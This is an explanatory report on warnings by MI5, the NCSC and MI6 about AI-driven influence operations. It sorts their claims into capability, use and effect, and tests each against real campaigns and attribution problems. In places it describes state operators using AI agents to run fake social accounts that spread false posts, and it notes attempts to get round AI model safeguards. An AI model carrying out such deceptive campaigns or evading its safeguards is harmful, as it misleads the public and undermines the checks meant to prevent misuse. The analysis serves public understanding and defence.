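# Security services' warnings about AI-driven influence operations, and the evidence from real campaigns

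## What is an influence operation, and what could AI change about it?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape what a target public thinks or does while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political movements and firms for hire run such operations, aimed at foreign publics or their own. Since 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and other security officials have warned that hostile states will use generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) to confuse the public and manipulate elections. Those warnings are hard to assess without knowing how an operation runs and how much of the work a model can do.

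Hiding the source is essential to an influence operation. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these operations as covert or deceptive efforts to sway an audience, whether or not the message is true. At an April 2026 hearing, published as the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, described 1,300 automated accounts, created in Iran, that posed as Scottish nationalists, some with photographs of young men in kilts. They vanished when Iran's internet went down. When they returned, they posted for a while about the supreme leader, then went back to Scottish independence. Plenty of Scots sincerely want independence, so the accounts could have argued for it for years while deceiving readers only about who was speaking.

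Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the US government had made the AIDS virus in a laboratory, knowing it was false. Misinformation is false content spread without that intent, for example by someone who believed during the pandemic that phone masts caused covid and warned the neighbours. A story that an intelligence officer plants as disinformation becomes misinformation when a reader believes it and passes it on.

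Officials do not always distinguish misinformation from disinformation. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), McCallum used "misinformation" for all inaccurate information, deliberate or not, and added that most of it is not the work of foreign spies. Survey figures can also combine the two. A survey by the regulator Ofcom found that 41% of UK adults online reported coming across false information, but this includes honest mistakes and domestic rumour as well as anything a foreign state planted. The House of Lords Library (2026) points out that no reliable figures exist for the reach of deliberate disinformation.

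### From theme to effect

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) uses cases handled by Meta's threat intelligence teams to divide online operations into ten phases, from acquiring the first email address to surviving a takedown. It includes only tactics that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, so no phase covers whether people changed their minds. A shorter sequence that includes the effect on the audience is more useful for judging what AI could change. An operator chooses a theme, produces content, builds accounts or websites, and distributes the content. Real people or news outlets must then pick up the content before it can change anything.

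Choosing a theme takes some research. According to the US Justice Department, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm in Saint Petersburg, tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments they drew. An AI model can do much of the reading in any major language and summarise what people are arguing about, which once took staff who knew the country. McCallum said in 2021 that troll farms more often deepen existing divisions than sow new ones.

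The largest saving is in producing content. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency ran a fake news site called PeaceData, which advertised for freelance writers and paid unwitting native speakers through PayPal. A language model now writes idiomatic English for almost nothing. It also avoids the misused idioms and the paragraphs pasted into hundreds of posts that used to give operations away. Goldstein and colleagues forecast both changes in January 2023, along with cheaper personalised messages and more propagandists. But PeaceData also asked its freelancers to share the articles with their own contacts, which a model doesn't have. People also still resist messages that contradict what they already think, however fluent the prose.

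Much the same holds for deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered recordings that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. In March 2022, a crude deepfake of President Zelensky appearing to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender circulated on social media. Newer tools would make the video look better, but they would not make the order plausible to soldiers who could check it with their officers.

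Operators need email addresses, phone numbers, internet connections and hosting to set up accounts and websites, which they then have to disguise. AI was already in use at this stage when PeaceData gave its invented staff computer-generated faces. The New York Times reported a much bigger step in September 2026, in a story republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Iran, China and groups in Israel had used freely downloadable Chinese models to build agents, which are programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messaging, with little human involvement. People who described the campaigns to the paper said they were crude. Setting up accounts faster also doesn't hide the phone numbers and connections that a platform can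 trace, and a new account still starts with no followers.

That leaves distribution, where most operations have failed. Nimmo and Hutchins distinguish targeted engagement, such as buying adverts or writing to a chosen reporter, from a method they call "post and pray", where the operator publishes material and leaves users to find it. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion, for example, once posted a blog about European politics on a forum devoted to Pakistan's civil service. Spamouflage, a large Chinese network, sometimes added popular hashtags, but its posts typically drew no response from outside the network.

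AI makes targeting easier, since a model can write a relevant reply to each of ten thousand strangers or hold a long private conversation with one of them. Volume also has some value. Recommendation feeds show people posts from accounts they do not follow, so each extra post is another chance to be noticed, and an operator who only wants to bury an awkward story can succeed with poor material. But people do not spend more time reading when there are more posts, and influence operations have always been short of readers rather than text, so even a thousand times more output achieves little if nobody sees it.

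Operations usually get past that problem when real people or media repeat their material. In 2016 Russian military intelligence invented a freelance journalist, "Alice Donovan", and real news websites published articles under that name. It also sent reporters and others emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign. An AI model could write good pitches, but an editor or a person with a large following must still decide to repeat the material, and the stolen emails had the advantage of being genuine. Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale grades operations in six categories by how far they have spread beyond their own accounts.

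The last stage, effect, is the hardest to measure. Goldstein and colleagues warn that clicks and shares are poor measures of influence. Even the operators struggle to learn whether they influenced anyone, which has let intelligence agencies exaggerate their successes to their own governments. AI might make individual messages more persuasive, but *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) leaves open whether the campaigns that use it shift public opinion.

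### Capability, use and effect

Public statements about AI and influence operations make three kinds of claim. A capability claim is that AI could be used to deceive people, a use claim is that a named actor has used it that way, and an effect claim is that this use changed beliefs or events. People often cite evidence for one kind as if it supported another.

A demonstration is enough to show that AI can do something. Goldstein and colleagues cite research in which survey respondents rated model-written articles as credible as real news. This shows that a model can write a credible article, but it is not evidence of what any government has done.

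Showing that an influence operation used AI requires proof that AI made the material and proof of who was behind it. A social media company can see the accounts but has trouble telling which text came from a model. The company that runs the model can see the requests but may not know where the results end up. The two can share what they know, but when an operator downloads an open model and runs it privately, as in the campaigns the Times described, no AI company has a record of the requests.

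Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators work from technical traces, payments and behaviour. The Scottish accounts, for example, stopped posting when Iran went offline, which revealed their origin. Sometimes a state has far better evidence. The US indictment of the Russian officers who hacked the Clinton campaign described leased servers, financial transactions and emails in detail that outside researchers can rarely match.

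Attribution can also succeed only in part, or not at all. In June 2026 VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, accused the Israeli firm BlackCore of operations ahead of the Scottish parliamentary elections, but it was unclear who had commissioned the work. A senior British official told the Foreign Affairs Committee that, after the disorder that followed the 2024 killings in Southport, her department had no specific indicators of foreign interference at the time, although there had been speculation about it in outside reports.

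Showing that an influence operation had an effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Neither would have taken place without the agency, so the effect is clear. Effects on votes are much harder to show, because a voter who saw a fake post also saw months of real news. Operators also have their own reasons to claim effects. When Instagram removed about a hundred of the agency's accounts just before the 2018 US midterms, the agency announced that it had already decided the results. Nobody took this seriously, but if people had believed it, the claim itself would have served the agency's aims.

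The claim "a state used AI to interfere in an election" can mean three things. The weakest is that the state has the tools and could interfere, and the evidence for this is a test of those tools. The second is that the state's operators used a model to make, say, five hundred posts about a candidate. Records from the platform or the AI company, together with attribution, could prove this, and it would be true even if no voter saw a post. The strongest is that the posts changed votes, the result or people's trust in it. Proving this would require some way of estimating what would have happened without the posts.

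The word "interfere" can refer to an attempt or to its effect. The British government defines foreign interference as covert activity designed to undermine the country's interests or institutions, so an operation can count as interference before it has any result. A newspaper reader, however, may well take the word to mean that something in the election changed. Philip Rycroft, who reviewed foreign interference in UK politics for the government in March 2026, called it persistent but found its impact "difficult to ascertain". The term "AI" is just as broad, since it covers both a campaign that agents ran from end to end and one that used a model only to translate a single leaflet.

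### Who does what in Britain

MI5 works against threats inside the country, including terrorism, espionage and covert interference by foreign states. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence abroad. *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026) describes GCHQ as the cyber and signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that helps organisations and individuals protect their devices and online services. Its remit covers a break-in at a political party's email server but not a false post about the party.

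The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on disinformation, rather than any of the four. Its National Security Online Information Team flags posts to platforms when it sees a risk to public safety or national security. The Home Office is responsible for the criminal offence of foreign interference, the Foreign Office deals with the states responsible, the housing and local government ministry runs elections policy, and Ofcom enforces platforms' legal duties. A Defending Democracy Taskforce brings them together with the police and the intelligence agencies. In 2021 McCallum described MI5 as having a "focused role" of detecting and calling out particularly damaging disinformation from abroad.

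The arrangement has not worked smoothly. Thornberry had asked two other ministers who was dealing with the Iranian accounts, and both named DSIT. The DSIT minister named Ofcom, whose chief executive had already replied that the legal threshold for action was high. Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence in September 2026 "to detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation, and that the Cabinet Office was understood to be leading the early work. A month later Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, was still urging the government to decide what the new body would do.

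### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express likelihood in fixed terms. In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the Probability Yardstick matches each term to a range:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
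| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. They rate their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. They can therefore judge an event highly likely with low confidence, meaning that the estimate could easily change. PHIA, the office that sets professional standards for intelligence assessment, expects analysts to use the probability yardstick and to explain any other wording about probability. The yardstick does not include "could" or "may", which politicians and agency heads tend to use in speeches.

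"Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead, because in ordinary English it sounds like a warning that something is coming. On the yardstick it means that the event is slightly less likely to happen than not. Suppose an assessment (this one is invented) reads, "There is a realistic possibility that a hostile state will use AI-generated video to disrupt the next general election." A sub-editor short of space cuts the opening words, and the headline becomes "Hostile state will use AI video to disrupt election, spies warn". The headline keeps "will" but drops the phrase that qualified it, so a probability below one half becomes a certainty, and the confidence rating is lost too.

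Readers may also assume from the headline that the video would work, which is a separate judgement with its own probability. If the same analysts thought it "unlikely" that such a video, once released, would change the result, the chance of both happening would be 40% to 50% multiplied by 25% to 35%, or roughly 10% to 18%. That is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick.

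## What has the head of MI5 said about AI and disinformation?

Ken McCallum became director general of MI5 in 2020 and has given a public update on threats to Britain in most years since. The 2021, 2022 and 2025 updates include a few sentences on disinformation from hostile states and much longer passages on terrorism, spying and sabotage. In October 2023 he said deepfakes could cause trouble. Two years later he stated as fact that states use AI to manipulate elections. He gave no example either time.

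| Date | What he said, in brief | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Foreign states run troll farms, but most misinformation has other sources | Use, without AI |
| November 2022 | Russia spreads disinformation and interferes in democracy | Use, without AI |
| October 2023 | Deepfakes could cause confusion, and various actors might use them | Capability |
| October 2024 | Online hatred and disinformation fed threats to candidates and public disorder | Effect, without AI |
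| October 2025 | States use AI to manipulate elections | Use |
| October 2026 | AI makes propaganda tailored to individuals | Capability or use, depending on the report |

### Before ChatGPT

In the July 2021 speech, which MI5 published in full, McCallum said foreign states try to interfere in British politics by seeking hidden relationships with politicians, stealing and leaking documents, and running troll farms on social media. He added that most misinformation was "not deliberate disinformation carefully crafted by foreign spies", though some of it was. He was describing what states were already doing, but he gave no case or figure to support the claim about troll farms. He did give a figure for a different threat, saying foreign spies had made more than 10,000 disguised approaches to people in Britain on professional networking sites.

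The head of MI5 made only one argument about whether influence operations work. He said foreign states would not invest in influencing other countries unless they believed they were "getting some benefit". This is a fair guide to what those states believe, but it doesn't show that any voter changed their mind. Intelligence agencies have exaggerated their successes to their own governments, and a state may also pay for trolling that only annoys a rival.

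McCallum also said that hostile actors were "bound to keep doing so" for as long as spreading false and divisive information was cheap and easy. Generative AI has since made the writing much cheaper, so his reasoning implies that Britain should expect more attempts, though not that a larger share of them will work.

He gave his next update on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) doesn't mention AI. It lists "disinformation" and "democratic interference" among Russia's covert methods, alongside cyber attacks, espionage and the use of oligarchs friendly to Putin. McCallum described Chinese influence as working through people. He said the Chinese authorities were cultivating contacts "to manipulate opinion in China's favour", including prominent parliamentarians and people much earlier in their public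 careers, who would gradually come to feel they owed something in return.

McCallum was telling the public that Russia interferes in democracy and that China manipulates opinion before most people had used a chatbot. He later added a claim about AI as one of the tools.

### "Confusion and dissension and chaos"

In October 2023 the heads of the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) appeared together in public for the first time. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had invited them to Stanford University in California. According to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit*, McCallum said there that deepfakes "clearly have potential to cause all kinds of confusion and dissension and chaos", and that various actors "might seek to use these technologies to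 influence public opinion".

McCallum was describing a capability, and he hedged the claim twice. "Potential" qualifies what deepfakes would do to society, and "might" qualifies whether anyone would use them for that. He named no state and specifically said that the users need not be the intelligence services of hostile countries, so they could also be domestic activists, fraudsters or teenagers.

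The head of MI5 stated only one thing as fact, that the technology had become significantly more sophisticated. Anyone could check that by comparing the stiff Zelensky deepfake of March 2022 with what the tools on sale eighteen months later could produce. But a convincing video would cause chaos only if a large audience believed it for long enough to act.

McCallum would not make a strong prediction about the next general election, and he said that monitoring disinformation was not MI5's main job. Both remarks fit the "focused role" he had described in 2021 and the division of work in Whitehall, where another department leads on disinformation. At the same event, Wray said the FBI had already seen people try to get round an AI model's safeguards, but to learn how to build a bomb rather than to spread disinformation.

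The head of MI5 made the "confusion" remark in October 2023, but people often date it to 2024 because coverage of that July's general election repeated it. He was speaking nine months before the vote, declined to make predictions about it, and described confusion and chaos as a possibility. When the remark is misdated to the summer of 2024, it sounds like an assessment of the campaign then under way, based on something MI5 had found.

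### The 2024 speech

McCallum gave his 2024 update on 8 October, three months after the election. *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, mentions AI only as a tool that MI5 was using "lawfully and ethically" to find threats in a very large volume of information.

The summary mentions disinformation once, in the part on terrorism rather than the part on hostile states. McCallum said the "insidious effect of internet hatred and disinformation" had played into threats to election candidates, the intimidation of communities and the disorder after the killings in Southport that summer. This is the closest he has come to claiming that disinformation had an effect, and he did not link it to AI or a foreign government. "Played into" means that false and hateful material was one cause among several, and it leaves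 open how large a cause it was.

The part on hostile states covered other subjects. MI5's investigations of state threats had risen by 48% in a year, Russia was hiring criminals and private investigators as proxies, and MI5 and the police had responded to twenty potentially lethal Iranian-backed plots since 2022. The summary may have left things out, so it doesn't prove that McCallum never mentioned AI deepfakes. But if he had announced that a foreign state had used AI against the British general election held three months earlier, a technology trade body is unlikely to have left that out.

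His other reported remarks from that year were about money and staff. In an interview recording that the Times obtained, described in *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024), he said that Britain had had a "20- to 30-year holiday" from serious conflict with large, sophisticated states, but that this was over and MI5 had made "uncomfortable choices" about what to cut back. Those cuts give MI5 a practical reason to leave most online falsehood to others.

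### October 2025: the claim becomes a fact

On 16 October 2025 McCallum said, "State actors exploit AI to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks." The full text, which the business group Hull & Humber Chamber republished as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), is more than two thousand words long and has no other sentence about AI and elections.

McCallum no longer hedges with "potential" and "might", as he did in 2023. He uses the present tense and refers to states rather than a range of possible actors. Yet the sentence doesn't name a state, election or technique, or give a date, and it isn't limited to Britain. Because MI5 works inside the UK, a British listener will probably assume that he meant British elections, but the sentence would be true if a single government had used a language model to write posts about a vote on another continent. The claim is quite likely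 to be true because so little is needed to make it true, but for the same reason the listener learns little from it.

The word "manipulate" adds a second difficulty. "Exploit AI to manipulate elections" can imply success, as "used a ladder to reach the roof" does, but it can equally describe an aim. McCallum's previous sentence encourages the first reading, because in it he said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance. A listener could reasonably conclude that terrorists are only trying to use AI, while states are already manipulating elections with it.

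He probably didn't mean that. Earlier in the same speech he said that attempts by "Russia-based figures" to use online platforms to spread violence, chaos and division in the UK had been "largely unsuccessful". He was talking only about Russia and the UK, and he didn't say whether the attempts involved AI, but this is the clearest indication in the speech of how much he thought online influence operations were achieving.

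Elsewhere in the speech McCallum supported his claims much better. As evidence that Russia hires proxies, he cited six people convicted that May and five men convicted in July of burning a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. For Chinese cyber espionage he named Salt Typhoon, a set of intrusions that Western governments had already exposed. For Iran he gave a count of more than twenty potentially lethal plots in a year. He said he couldn't itemise MI5's most recent disruptions, which is understandable, but he cited cases that were already public, which he didn't do for AI and elections.

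McCallum also said in the speech that the number of people under investigation for state threat activity had risen by 35% in a year. He said this activity included espionage against Parliament, universities and infrastructure, and he described states commissioning surveillance, sabotage, arson and violence. Because the figure covers MI5's caseload across all of this activity, it doesn't show whether AI-driven influence operations grew.

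McCallum's warning about exaggeration concerned autonomous systems that might one day escape human control, which he discussed directly after the passage on terrorists, states and MI5's own use of AI. He mentioned "the risk of hype and scare-mongering" and promised to choose his words carefully, then said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" harm. He attached no such qualifications to his claim about something already happening.

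News coverage followed his emphasis. Insurance Journal (2025) opened with AI systems acting beyond human control and repeated the point about elections in half a sentence, in a list of ways people were using AI. The AI passage in the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* covered the technology's benefits and the recklessness of ignoring its potential for harm.

### What moved between 2023 and 2025

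The change of wording could be innocent. Dozens of countries held elections between 2023 and 2025, generative AI became cheap and common, and it would be surprising if no government's propagandists had tried it. An official who said "might" in 2023 could honestly say "do" in 2025 after seeing a few cases. The 2025 sentence was also part of a brief list of current misuses that led into the passage on autonomous AI, and a speechwriter fitting a point into twelve words will drop the qualifications first.

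An unsupported statement from the head of MI5 still deserves some weight, because he sees reports that the public does not, and his reputation would suffer if he were found to have invented a threat. But his word can't replace evidence. In the same speech, McCallum acknowledged that judges had "justly criticised" MI5 after it gave false evidence to three courts in a legal dispute with the BBC. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that even a careful institution can make false official assertions, and that outsiders discovered this one because they could test it.

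McCallum's change from "might" to "do" is also less significant than it looks for whether elections are in danger. He moved from describing what AI could be used for to describing how it is used, but he has not said in any of these updates that AI changed the outcome of a vote, how many people voted or whom they believed. The summary "MI5 warns that hostile states will use AI to confuse the public and manipulate elections" joins remarks he made two years apart. In 2023 he said that AI might be used to cause confusion, without specifying by whom. In 2025 he described manipulation as something already happening. Neither remark was a forecast.

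He also did not use the terms that British intelligence analysts use for probability. A reader can't tell whether "exploit" rests on a judgement of "almost certain" with high confidence or "likely" with low confidence. Nobody expects a percentage in a speech, but the difference would matter a good deal to a minister deciding how much to spend on the problem.

### October 2026: propaganda for one

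By McCallum's next update, on 13 October 2026, AI had become one of his main subjects, for reasons other than elections. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders in cyber security. He also discussed drones, terrorists' use of AI to plan attacks, and bioweapons, the misuse that worried him most. He spoke about the danger from AI itself too, saying that humans have never had to face an actor more intelligent than they are.

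Reuters reported McCallum as saying that AI was producing tailored propaganda and material for individuals. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI *can* produce propaganda tailored to each person. The Reuters version means that someone is already using AI this way, while Constantin's means only that it is possible. Both reports mention propaganda only briefly, and neither gives an example.

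It is also unclear whose propaganda he had in mind. Reuters listed the remark under AI, not under its separate entries for Russia and Iran. A foreign government could use material written for one person to sway a swing voter, but such material is at least as useful to a terrorist recruiter, who needs to win over a few people completely rather than shift millions slightly.

One public example of AI-made terrorist propaganda is a video bulletin that Islamic State supporters made after the 2024 attack on a concert hall near Moscow. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, mentioned its AI-generated newsreader, who wore a helmet and combat fatigues, in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026). The bulletin is evidence that extremists use AI to make propaganda, but not that they tailor it to different viewers, since everyone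 who watched it saw the same newsreader.

McCallum's wording on terrorists' attack planning became firmer between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he said that would-be terrorists "try" to use AI. In 2026, Constantin reports, he said that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" for better reconnaissance and better methods of attack. He still gave no names, and "seeking" leaves open whether the AI helped them, but "caught" indicates that he based the claim on actual MI5 cases. His remark about propaganda included no such indication.

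According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), McCallum said that unsophisticated actors "may have a capability uplift" from AI if governments failed to put effective guardrails around it. He also spoke of adversaries trying "to divide our communities and turn us against one another", and mentioned Russian trolls in connection with the Southport disorder.

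Pandith thought he had said too little about how people become divided. She welcomed his emphasis on resilience but noted that he mentioned social media's "polarizing algorithms" only in passing, although in her view they create the echo chambers in which young people turn to extremism. If she is right, the AI that matters most for social division may be the systems that choose which posts people see, which platforms used long before chatbots could write posts. However, her expertise is in extremism and terrorism, and her criticism was about radicalisation, so it doesn't necessarily apply to elections, where the aim is usually to influence or discourage ordinary voters.

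McCallum also offered his own temperament as a reason to take him seriously. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, quotes him as saying that in thirty years he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" and that he was "not easy to alarm". This is a decent argument when the threat is terrorism. MI5 learns afterwards whether a suspected plot was real, for example by finding explosives, and an officer who gets that feedback often enough should become good at telling serious threats from idle talk. Officers rarely find out whether an influence operation changed any votes, so thirty years of experience offer much less practice at judging such operations.

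### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the same speech, McCallum spoke about the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which could in principle supply what the earlier statements lacked. It is part of MI5 and draws on experts from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious and organised crime, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". The government had announced a wider set of measures a day earlier in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

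The centre will produce all-source assessments, in which analysts can draw on secret reporting, technical data, police information and newspapers to reach an overall judgement. This approach is well suited to assessing AI-driven influence operations because platforms, AI companies and intelligence services each hold only part of the evidence.

McCallum said the centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico report cited by Constantin. Otherwise different departments might arrive with competing views. The confusion over who was dealing with the fake Scottish accounts run from Iran shows why this appeals to him. But if analysts disagree about whether AI has made a campaign more effective, a minister is better off knowing that, and a single agreed version can hide it unless the centre reports its confidence along with its conclusion.

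MI5 already has two bodies of this kind, and they are the best guide to what the new one will do. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), founded in 2003, reports to the director general but reaches its assessments independently, according to MI5's *Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre*. It sets the national terrorism threat level and sends warnings to government departments and the police. The other body dates from June 2017, according to MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*. Its staff come from many departments, and it assesses espionage, assassination and interference in British democracy for readers across government.

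The state threats team's remit may overlap with those of other bodies. If a hostile state released a deepfake of a party leader during a campaign, the interference would fall to the team that has covered interference since 2017, and the deepfake would seem to fall to AITAC. The prime minister's planned National Centre for Information Defence would also have an interest. Someone will have to decide which of them writes the "single version of the truth".

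It is not yet clear whether AITAC will publish anything. If it follows its two predecessors, most of its work will stay inside government. JTAC regularly publishes only the threat level, a single word with a fixed meaning, such as "severe", which means that an attack is highly likely. The word is useful because people know what it means and can see when it changes, but the reasoning behind it stays secret. A similar scale for AI would be harder to design, since one word could hardly describe threats as different as a bioweapon, a drone and a fake video of a cabinet minister.

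A short public judgement on influence operations alone would be easier. It could give the number of operations against Britain in which the centre had established the use of AI, the states responsible, and how far the material had spread, with a confidence rating for each. None of this would have to reveal an agent or an intercept. The judgement would also test McCallum's 2025 sentence. The centre is meant to separate bluster from reality, so it would need to be free to say when MI5's speeches exaggerate, even though it sits in the agency he runs. JTAC's independence from the director general on matters of judgement is a useful model.

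## What have other security and intelligence bodies warned?

Western officials broadly agree on which states run influence operations against them, almost always naming Russia, China and Iran, but they describe AI's part in those operations very differently. Britain's cyber agency predicted in 2023 how AI would affect the next general election. US intelligence agencies reported in 2024 how foreign operators were already using it, then left foreign election interference out of their 2026 annual assessment. The chief of MI6 listed Russian propaganda and the dangers of AI as separate problems in her first speech and linked them in her second, a year later.

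### Forecasts for the 2024 British election

The National Cyber Security Centre published its annual review on 14 November 2023, a month after McCallum talked about deepfakes in California and with a general election due by January 2025. The centre warned that language models "will almost certainly be used to generate fabricated content", that "hyper-realistic bots" would make disinformation easier to spread, and that the media manipulation behind deepfake campaigns "will likely become more advanced". This central passage is quoted in a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *UK's Cybersecurity Centre says AI Poses a "Significant Area of Risk"* (2023).

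Unlike McCallum, the NCSC used terms from the probability yardstick, but only for two of its three predictions. It gave no probability for the one about bots, so readers can't tell whether the analysts were surer of it than of the other two or just left the term out.

The prediction they were surest of would have taken very little to come true. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year by then, and one person asking it for a fake news story would have been enough. The other two predictions are about how hard an operator has to work and how good the fakes look. None of the three covers how many voters would see the material or believe it, so someone could accept them all and still expect an uneventful election.

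In its own release about the review, the NCSC (2023) was far more specific about hacking. It cited Snake, malware that Russia's Federal Security Service had used for nearly two decades and that the NCSC and its allies had exposed that May. It also described a "persistent effort" to break into the personal email accounts of people involved in politics, which are usually less well protected than their office accounts. It had set up an alert service for those at high risk. It gave no case of AI-made disinformation, partly because false posts are outside its remit.

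The NCSC also found in the release that Russian cyber activity had hurt Ukraine less than many people expected, partly because Ukraine's defences were well developed. It made no similar judgement about disinformation. The effects of disinformation are harder to check than those of a cyberattack, where an agency can see whether a system went down.

British voting is hard to hack because voters mark a paper ballot with a pencil, as SecurityWeek's *UK Cybersecurity Center Says ‘Deepfakes’ and Other AI Tools Pose a Threat* noted. That leaves the campaign as the place where AI could do damage.

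Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy was already examining online threats to democracy when Rishi Sunak called the election for 4 July 2024. Its chair, Margaret Beckett, told him in a letter that the country must be ready for foreign interference. Rowe's *Election warning about deepfakes* reports that she named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries seeking to interfere, and listed cyber attacks on institutions, the hacking of prominent people and online disinformation as the risks. She wrote that deepfakes had the potential "to mislead the public and cause disorder".

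Beckett stated that four countries wanted to interfere, but said only that deepfakes might do harm. She did not write that those governments were preparing deepfakes for the British election, though a hurried reader could easily conclude that. Her committee also relied on what witnesses told it, and the early election had stopped it from questioning two of the ministers responsible.

The practical part of the letter was stronger because it did not depend on intelligence that a foreign state was planning a deepfake. Beckett observed that the government's anti-fraud campaign did not seem to teach people how to recognise a deepfake, and she asked the Electoral Commission to publish guidance. She also pointed out that Ofcom's new powers over online harms would probably arrive after the vote.

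### MI6 puts AI and Russian propaganda together

Blaise Metreweli gave her first public speech as chief of MI6 in December 2025. She had studied psychology and AI and run the service's technology work as "Q", so she was better placed than most officials to explain how AI helps propagandists. In the published text, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (Metreweli, 2025), she listed Russian tactics that fall just short of war, including arson, drones over airports and "propaganda and influence operations that crack open and exploit fractures within societies". She did not mention AI in that list.

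Elsewhere in the speech, she mentioned AI mostly in connection with robots, drones and new weapons. She did say that "hyper-personalised tools could become a new vector for conflict and control", which is a tentative claim about what the tools could do. She also complained about algorithms that "flatter our biases and fracture our public squares", meaning the systems that choose what people see. That complaint is similar to Pandith's criticism of McCallum's 2026 speech.

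Metreweli was much bolder about disinformation in general. She said that it "manipulates our understanding of each other and ourselves", and that falsehood spreads faster than fact. She made these claims about its effects without qualification or an example, so listeners could not judge how much manipulation she meant or how many people had been deceived.

On 5 December 2026, the head of MI6 told the Doha Forum in Qatar, "We should expect increased cognitive warfare ahead", according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). She said this was because Russia was dramatically increasing its misinformation budget and AI was making it possible to manipulate people individually on a large scale. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), also reported her saying that AI is being used "to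 accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust".

MI6 may have good sources for the claim about the budget, since foreign intelligence services exist to find out such things. But Metreweli gave no figure, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee more influence. Her statement that "Technology makes deception cheap," in the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026), is easier to defend, because translations by language models cost less than translations by people.

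She illustrated the warning with a story from that week about a "completely fake" call between Andy Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In a purported transcript, the two men agreed that the war in Ukraine should continue. According to the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine (*MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia's Information War Against the West*, 2026), The Guardian traced the document to an anonymous post in Japanese on 1 December. Russian state media spread it, and Moscow summoned the British and French ambassadors. On 4 December, Britain and France jointly denied that the call had taken place.

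The transcript is a good example of disinformation but, as Meanwhile in Ukraine points out, nobody has shown that a model wrote it. A person with some knowledge of diplomacy could have written it in an evening. It spread as far as it did because state broadcasters repeated it and a government treated it as genuine, and Russia could do both long before chatbots existed. Metreweli also described false air-raid alerts in Kyiv that warned of incoming nuclear attacks, but she didn't attribute those to AI either.

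Better support for her claim was already public. In July 2026, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine, the British government released more information about Rybar, a Russian influence network that it says uses AI-generated content. On 13 July it sanctioned ten more Rybar affiliates, bringing the number of people and organisations sanctioned for Russian information warfare since October 2024 to 106. Because the sanctions name their targets, journalists and researchers can investigate them. But the 106 were sanctioned for all kinds of information warfare, so not all of them necessarily used AI.

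Metreweli told the Doha audience that MI6 is "in the room for debates about safety and sovereignty" and works with the AI labs, which she said gives it "an unusual and privileged view". This access lends weight to what she says about the abilities of the next models. It matters less for influence operations, where the uncertainty is about how readers respond to a message, which the labs can't see.

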